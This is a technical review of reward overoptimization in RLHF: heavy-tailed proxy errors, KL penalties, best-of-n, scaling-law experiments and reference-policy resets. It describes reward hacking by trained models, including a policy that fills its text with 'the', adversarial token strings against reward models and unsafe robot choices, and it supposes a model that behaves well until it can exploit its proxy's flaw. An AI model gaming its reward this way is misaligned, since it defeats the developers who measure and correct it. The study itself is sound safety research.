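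The exponential formula gives a short explanation. The weight $e^{U/\beta}$ is equal to $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the penalized policy changes the distribution of $V$ exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect. The error uses up KL divergence but doesn't reduce the true reward at a given β. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at 2 nats gains 1.4 units of true reward, compared with 2 units for a perfect proxy. (The argument needs $Z$ to be finite for every β. An exponential tail is technically light, but it makes $Z$ infinite once β is small enough.)

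Tails also matter when an agent selects high-scoring outcomes without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536, giving the true reward a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1. True reward kept rising when the errors were normal. When they were heavy-tailed, it typically peaked between n = 100 and n = 1,000, then declined. It never rose noticeably above the reference level when the errors came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

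The tail of the true reward, or goal, also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both the goal and the error follow power laws, the proxy still tracks the goal very well at the extremes if the goal has the thicker tail. For a goal between 0 and 1 with power-law error, they suggest selecting at least the top $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ or so, as a fraction, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe selection is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With smaller selections, the average goal falls sharply, but only back to its level without any selection.

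Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weakest part of the positive result. The open reward models they examined look light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues observed falling gold scores. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true reward are dependent, so that the responses a reward model overrates most may tend to be bad ones.

They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but true reward still stops growing. Let the true reward be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come mostly from the noisy region. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true reward as 0, but it should be 1, the top of that region.)

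Moving the noise to responses with true rewards between −2 and −1 is a small change, but it makes the result worse than the reference. The proxy still has a correlation of about 0.8 with the true reward, but the top one in 1,800 responses by proxy score have an average true reward nearly one standard deviation below the reference's. Selecting that fraction puts the policy 7.5 nats from the reference. The sub-Gaussian bound still holds, since it allows a loss of up to 3.9 standard deviations at that distance. Light tails therefore limit the size of the loss but don't ensure a gain.

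Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence between the goal and the error. If the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, stricter selection keeps improving the goal even when the two are correlated. In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer.

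### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

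They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. Selecting high-scoring responses would raise average reward far more at the same distance. This search found nothing like the enormous rewards at a small KL distance that the theorem describes.

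These tests are reasonable evidence that the two models' scores are light-tailed in the range that sampling can reach. They provide little evidence about events as rare as those in the table above, which begin at one in a billion. The search covered a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences. The tests also measured the proxy reward, not its error or the harm a response could do.

Later measurements mostly agree that the proxy is light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem, and found that the upper tails closely matched a truncated normal distribution.

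But a light-tailed proxy can still select bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect responses often had higher variance, which can let them dominate the highest scores.

The result can also depend on the reference policy. *Whether or Where?* tested one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, on programming problems. Best-of-n performance fell by 0.011 between its peak and n = 32 with responses from Llama 3 8B, but by 0.178 with responses from Claude 3 Haiku. The high-scoring errors in these tests were polished answers, not malformed ones. A test of a reward model's tails therefore tests the reward model and the reference policy together.

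Estimating the shape of a tail is hard even with plenty of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied the tail index to the toxicity of text from four language models. The index is positive for power-law tails and around zero for exponential or normal ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

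Zhou also found that the choice of scale could create a false heavy tail. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 gave an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, but converting them to log-odds gave estimates between −0.18 and 0. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models would take at least 31,400 prompts per model. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

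There is much less evidence about the lower tail of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots gold scores, which come from another reward model, for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions are skewed towards low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has zero skewness). This modest departure from normality is far from sufficient evidence of unlimited harm.

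*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm by rating the severity of factual errors from 0 to 4. Across 10,000 questions, the frequency of errors fell more slowly than exponentially as severity increased in 17 of 21 open models. A scale that stops at 4 can't show a true heavy tail, because a fabricated court ruling gets the same maximum score whether it embarrasses a student or sends someone to prison. Wang also used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, which is perhaps more informative. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models.

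### Clipping the proxy

An obvious reply to the heavy-tail theorem is to clip the proxy reward so that no response can score above a fixed maximum. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that clipping can distort a goal with high stakes. For instance, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

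Clipping limits a harmful action's score but not the damage it does. A proxy clipped to a range of 10 units can still score the one-in-a-million harmful action 10 units above everything else, and at β = 1 the optimal policy then takes it 2.2% of the time, as before. If the action causes a loss of 50 million units instead of 50, the average loss rises from about 1.1 units to about 1.1 million, while the proxy scores, the penalty and the KL divergence stay the same.

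Because the probability ratio is capped at about 22,000 here, the optimal policy's expected harm is at most about 22,000 times the reference's. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much expected harm the reference does, including harm from actions nobody has seen it take.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that measuring the proxy's tail can miss a heavy tail in the error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the proxy is bounded and the true reward has a heavy tail on the downside, the error must have a heavy tail on the upside. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for the proxy to be light-tailed when both the error and the true reward are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may happen in practice, especially when a deployed algorithm changes its own environment, though they call this discussion speculative.

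They illustrate the concern with a simulated recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 randomly chosen versions of the algorithm, estimated and actual user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest estimated score had an actual score of 986, while the highest actual score of any version was 56,539. The error appeared heavy-tailed, apparently because each recommendation influenced what the user wanted next.

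### Would training find these policies?

The theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that certain policies exist, but training may never reach them, because the model is unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion response. If it did, a score thousands of times higher than normal would be easy to spot in the training logs. This is a good reason to doubt that present methods would jump straight to the policies in the table. The argument is weaker for an agent that understands how its reward works and can plan its way to an extreme outcome without first finding it by chance.

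Extreme scores are also easier to reach if small steps lead to them. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with a deliberately flawed reward, whose heavy-tailed error depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. They used an adaptive KL penalty with a target divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Each extra "the" raised the score, so training did not have to find a rare text by luck. The flaw was artificial, and clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

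Kwa and colleagues expect the type of KL control to matter, based on an informal argument about incentives. Under a fixed penalty, they think proxy reward and KL divergence will probably both keep growing, which could allow true reward to grow too. Under a fixed budget, or a penalty that adapts to meet a target, they expect true reward to end up near the reference level. A policy that has used its whole KL budget can make its reward hacking more extreme only by hacking less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. Once hacked responses supply most of the proxy reward, the quality of the others matters less to the total.

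To test heavy tails in training, Zhang and colleagues raised the proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would choose the same ones, but extreme scores influence reinforcement learning much more. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

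They saw a similar contrast when they trained a model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 directly with strings of tokens that need not make sense. The heavy upper tail came from the reward model's weaknesses, even though such models look light-tailed on ordinary text. However, both comparisons used the same β of 1 for every penalty. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty for the same change in policy. This may explain some of their advantage, and a KL penalty with a larger β might have done better than the one tested.

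## Measured true reward as policies move away

The theorems so far bound how bad the worst policy at a given distance can be. Optimization may never find that policy, so experimenters have also measured the true reward of the policies it does produce. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022, and many later ones copy its design.

### The 2022 experiment

Fitting a curve for true reward would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues let a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. The experiment had four stages:

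1. The reference policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned from human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the experimenters kept for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000.
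4. The experimenters optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

The gold scores were rescaled to have a variance of 1 and to average 0 under the reference, so a negative average means a result worse than the reference.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. These formulas fitted the average gold scores well:

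$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ controls the gain and $b$ controls how quickly it erodes. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), also predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.

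### Where the gain runs out

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. It falls back to the reference's level at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to the reference's level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

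If $x$ is the distance divided by the distance at which the gain peaks, the gain as a fraction of its peak is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning. The coefficients cancel, so each method's curve is the same for all proxies.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain, best-of-n (% of peak) | Gain, reinforcement learning (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 85 |
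| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 83 | 92 |
| 4 | 0 | 61 |
| 7.4 | −195 | 0 |
| 16 | −800 | −155 |

In the fitted range, true reward falls smoothly after its peak. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, a policy has lost 17% of the peak gain over the reference policy under best-of-n and 8% under reinforcement learning, so it is still better than the reference. Under best-of-n, if the peak is at n = 100, the whole gain is lost only at about n = 5 million.

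Both formulas predict losses that grow without limit as distance increases. If the gold score is sub-Gaussian, neither can hold at every distance, because Mroueh's bound keeps the average from falling more than $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$ below the reference. The best-of-n formula eventually falls in proportion to $d^2$, so it must fail by $d = (a + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma)/b$. The reinforcement learning formula may not fail until much further out. The bound still allows unlimited losses as distance grows, but at a limited rate.

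### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct methods such as DPO fit the policy to human choices without training a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods avoid overoptimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

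Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties usually did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the fits don't show which of the two is better. Correcting for the methods' known bias towards long answers didn't remove the decline.

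These methods never use a reward model to score unfamiliar responses, so the decline needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that too many policies fit the data equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison favouring A over B and one favouring B over A. A policy that always gives C, which nobody has judged, fits these data as well as one that splits its probability between A and B. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

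### More data and better proxies

Gao and colleagues found that training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one and tests it with newer models. Suppose that rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons. A policy within a KL budget of $K$ then has a gain in true reward of at most

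$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average. A KL budget much larger than $\log(1+2pM)$ can't raise this ceiling, but it leaves more room for overoptimization.

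Once there are plenty of relevant comparisons, ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by only about 2.3 nats. The formula gives this growth rate but not the right budget, because $p$ is unknown. It also doesn't predict how far true reward falls if the budget is too large.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the experimenters drew 8,192 responses and found the n with the highest average gold score. These peak gains closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A straight line in $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well, but the square root fitted the larger ones better. The experimenters got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses exponentially to imitate KL-penalized training, although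 they did not train a policy.

Larger proxies also help. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in $b$ affects the peak strongly. If $b$ falls from $a/2$ to $a/3$, the peak occurs at 7.4 times the original KL divergence and is about 80% higher.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, find that this benefit continues with judges that are larger than the policy. Their judges are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters learned from votes on Reddit stories, then labelled data for smaller judges, which in turn trained policies with up to 8 billion parameters. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold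 rating from 1,488 to 1,719. (These are Elo ratings, calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess.)

But a proxy that is more accurate on the validated distribution isn't necessarily safer to optimize once the policy moves away from it. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss hold up equally well under optimization. But in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, yet produced policies with lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Even within one training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

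### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Later results on policy size are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. However, direct methods such as IPO use the same network as policy and implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger proxy. Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size but kept the judge at 4 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step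 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings. The largest policy's earlier peak may mean that stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment didn't test this. It also measured training steps, and two policies can move different distances in the same number of steps.

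### Why true reward falls

In the 2022 experiment, proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between that slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the later decline in true reward, which $b$ controls, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary noise would only have slowed its rise. On this reading, $b$ is smaller for larger proxies because they handle unfamiliar responses better.

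*From Curiosity to Caution* provides more direct evidence. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A poor prediction means the response is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers that response's score. As n increased, true reward under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, but it kept improving with the adjusted scores. Both methods have the same ratio cap at each n, so the difference came from how the proxy scored unfamiliar responses.

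True reward doesn't always decline when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds a constant to the true reward. Every score is wrong by the same amount, so the ranking is still correct and best-of-n keeps improving true reward.

### The same KL divergence reached in different ways

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n before its gold reward peaked, and the decline afterward also took more KL divergence. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement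 learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, and its gold score turned negative only beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about $10^{87}$ samples to reach that distance. A KL limit of 200 nats would not protect against the one-in-a-million harmful action. The average gold score stayed positive that far because of how this proxy and training method behaved, and another combination could do much worse at the same distance.

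KL divergence may not predict how much a policy overoptimizes, even when training methods are similar. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied training that rewards a policy for staying random instead of penalizing its distance from the reference. At similar KL divergences, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse.

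Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. It also doesn't cover every way of controlling distance, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a higher true reward from periodically resetting the reference policy than from the theoretically equivalent weaker penalty.

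Weakening the penalty can improve true reward if the policy hasn't yet reached the point where true reward peaks. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The estimated KL divergences at those ratings were only 0.06 and 0.89, so all these policies may have been on the rising part of the curve. The result doesn't show that weak penalties are safe over longer training.

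### Training a new proxy in each round

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same, each round adds $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$. The total is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

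The extra rounds add $b\,d\log k$. The formula also implies that $k$ rounds multiply both the peak distance and the peak gain by $k$, so the benefit keeps growing as $k$ increases. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail for large $k$.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 million or 160 million. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original reference each time was the most reliable approach.

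Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from the previous round instead. When Wolf and colleagues tried this, policies that had overoptimized early didn't recover, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula assumes that the total distance is divided into short rounds, so this isn't a clean test of it. But the result suggests that a new proxy can't be relied on to repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

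### Mistakes that the gold model shares

A gold score comes from another model, so it can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole, which is wrong but had a higher gold score of 0.55.

If the proxy learns a mistake from the gold model, exploiting that mistake raises both scores. The experiment then records a gain where people would see a loss, and true reward may peak before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be correlated. They also note that human labellers sometimes choose responses that only appear to match what they want, which their experiment leaves out.

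Newer, larger gold models can still share the proxies' weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the gold judge, the smaller judges and the policies. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show that it can judge stories from an optimized policy. In one run, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating had the same opening line.

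Raychev and colleagues also asked a different Qwen3 model to compare the policies that the two kinds of judge had trained. It preferred the direct-answer judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

### Measuring outcomes instead

Robot simulations avoid some of these problems because experimenters can check what happened without relying on another reward model. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a robot policy that proposes n short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the beginning of the highest-scoring sequence, then chooses again. The experimenters added errors to this simulator but measured the results in an accurate one.

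The first two rows of the table cover all 60 test cases. The other rows cover individual tasks that Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed strong effects, with only ten attempts at each n.

| Setting | n | Safe completion (%) | Attempts with a safety violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, flawed scoring | 1 → 75 | 43.8 → 47.0 | 10.3 → 9.1 |
| All cases, accurate scoring | 1 → 75 | 43.8 → 49.8 | 10.3 → 4.5 |
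| Handing over a soda, flawed scoring | 5 → 75 | 50 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Placing a banana, flawed scoring | 5 → 50 | 60 → 20 | 40 → 80 |

On average, flawed scoring reduced the benefit of a larger n but didn't make the robot perform worse than it did without selection. Performance on some individual tasks, however, got much worse as n grew. A stricter safety rule wouldn't have solved the problem. When the experimenters accepted only movements that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe, unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75.

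Best-of-75 has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 3.3 nats for each choice, but the robot makes up to 40 choices per attempt, so the divergence over a whole attempt could reach 133 nats. Experiments on single chatbot responses don't include this accumulation or the new situations that earlier actions create.

Average performance can also improve while a particular failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained against a reward model that judges camera input completed more tasks, but they also misunderstood the task in a specific way more often. A curve of average true reward would have shown only the improvement.

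Average losses can be large too. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied robot controllers that plan by sampling movements and scoring them with a reward learned from human preferences. Khattar and colleagues report that this planning reduced the true task return by up to 76%, and that choosing the best of n plans could be worse than taking a single action.

None of these experiments tests a policy that deliberately manipulates its proxy. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to do this and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The gradual decline after the peak gives developers time to notice and stop. But a policy that understood its proxy could behave well until it found a serious flaw and then exploit it at once, so the true reward might fall suddenly.

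## Training steps, moving references and dropped penalties

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through thousands of small updates. Most algorithms limit the size of each update, but this doesn't limit the total distance from the starting policy. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents also move the reference policy during training, or don't penalize distance from it.

### Small updates and large totals

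Algorithms such as GRPO generate a batch of responses, then make the high-scoring ones more likely. They usually clip the update: once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction (often 20%), the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. But clipping applies to each token separately, so if each of a response's 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, clipping never takes effect, even though the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

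The next batch comes from the updated policy, and clipping measures change from that policy. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training language models to use tools, describes clipping as preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the ratio in its training objective compares the policy only with its own current version.

Small steps can add up quickly because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the policy 0.0001 nats. The policy ends up about 1 nat from its start if the updates all push in the same direction, but only about 0.01 nats away if their directions are unrelated. Optimizing one fixed proxy tends to push in a consistent direction, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

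For rare harms, a limit on each update is much weaker than a limit on total distance from the reference policy. Suppose each update can move the policy by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence, and every update uses the full amount to raise the probability of a harmful action that the reference takes one time in a million. After 12 updates, the policy takes that action just over half the time and is about 6.2 nats from the reference, although the 12 limits add up to only 0.12 nats. A limit of 0.12 nats on total distance would keep the action's probability to at most 1.4%.

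Developers can also limit the number of training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a final training stage of 1,700 steps that used preference-model rewards only in the last 400, because the company had found that longer training on those rewards may lead to reward hacking. This is a form of early stopping, but a step count is only a rough measure of distance, since the learning rate and the rewards also affect how far each step moves the model.

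### Resetting the reference

A penalty towards a fixed reference grows as the policy moves away. To let training continue, some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which reduces the penalty to zero. The exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy predicts the effect. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the first two rounds give

$$\pi_1(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2(x) \propto \pi_1(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{2r(x)/\beta}$$

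and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta} = \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/(\beta/k)}$$

If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, $k$ rounds at penalty strength β lead to the same policy as one round at strength β/k with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this result, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states it independently. The result assumes that the proxy stays the same throughout. For a proxy with a range of $B$, the cap on the probability ratio rises from $e^{B/\beta}$ to $e^{kB/\beta}$.

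The next table applies the result to the one-in-a-million harmful action, which the proxy overrates by 10 units, with β = 2 in every round.

| Round | Equivalent β | Probability of the harmful action | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
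| 4 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

A developer who tracked only the distance from the current reference would find it small in the fourth round, when the harmful action is almost certain.

DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, giving 26 rounds. If every round had reached its optimum, the result would have been equivalent to a single round with a coefficient of about 0.00004. The rounds probably stopped short of that, so this calculation likely overstates how far the model moved.

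### When resets beat a weaker penalty

If the equivalence holds, resets should have no advantage over a smaller β. The gradient regularization study tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model standing in for the true reward. One group kept a fixed reference, and the other reset it every 200 steps. The experimenters tuned β separately for each method. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries.

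| Model | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Fixed reference (%) | With resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

One Pythia 1B run used a fixed reference with β = 0.06, and another reset its reference and used β = 0.3. After 1,200 steps their proxy rewards were roughly similar, about as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. A third run kept the original reference and lowered β in stages, so that its ideal policy matched the reset run's in each round. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

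The paper's explanation is that resets lead the policy to regions where the proxy is more accurate. After each reset, the gradient (the direction and size of the push on the policy's parameters) grew sharply while the proxy reward rose, then shrank once the reward levelled off. By that point the policy was in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters affected the proxy reward less and the proxy scored its responses more accurately. The next round's penalty kept the policy near that region instead of near the original policy.

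To support this, the paper proves a link between sharp peaks in the proxy and the proxy's errors. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and language models don't strictly meet these assumptions. It also doesn't rule out a proxy with a flat region that is wrong throughout. Another possible reason for the gap is that the experiments placed the KL estimate in the loss, which Shah and colleagues found gives incorrect gradients. The formula may therefore not describe the policies that training was optimizing toward.

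In a second experiment, on general instructions, resets didn't help consistently. A fixed penalty did better than resets with models of 1.5 billion parameters (a win rate of 27.6% against 27.1%) and 3 billion (52.8% against 49.2%). The best method at every size had no KL penalty and instead discouraged large gradients directly. With 3 billion parameters, its win rate was 59.2%, against 44.2% for training without any regularization. Training can therefore reduce overoptimization without penalizing distance from the reference.

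### What current recipes do

Published recipes for reasoning and agent training differ in how they treat the reference:

- **A penalty towards a reference model.** *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trains open base models to reason, includes one. So does *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which trains agents to avoid needless tool calls. According to the gradient regularization study, the Kimi K2 team kept the penalty for stability.
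- **A moving reference.** DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case. The ProRL recipe for long reasoning runs also resets its reference, and the gradient regularization study reports that its developers did so to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward.
- **No penalty.** *DAPO* (2025), an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning, removed it. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models on very long outputs, followed DAPO, and *DeepTool* sets its KL coefficient to zero. The gradient regularization study lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as further examples.

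DAPO removes the penalty because it considers the restriction unnecessary, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. It therefore no longer assumes that optimization leaves the policy near the reference. Instead, it relies on the quality of the reward, which scores each answer by whether it matches the known solution.

Other recipes keep a penalty but measure it from a recent version of the policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the policy that generated the latest responses, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to its recent data for that data to remain useful.

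Zhang develops the same idea for agents, penalizing divergence from the copy of the model that generated the responses, which is often outdated. The method therefore needs no separate reference model. If the penalty applies to complete responses, the exponents can add up from one version to the next, as they do under resets. The objective does not pull the policy back towards the model that the developers originally checked.

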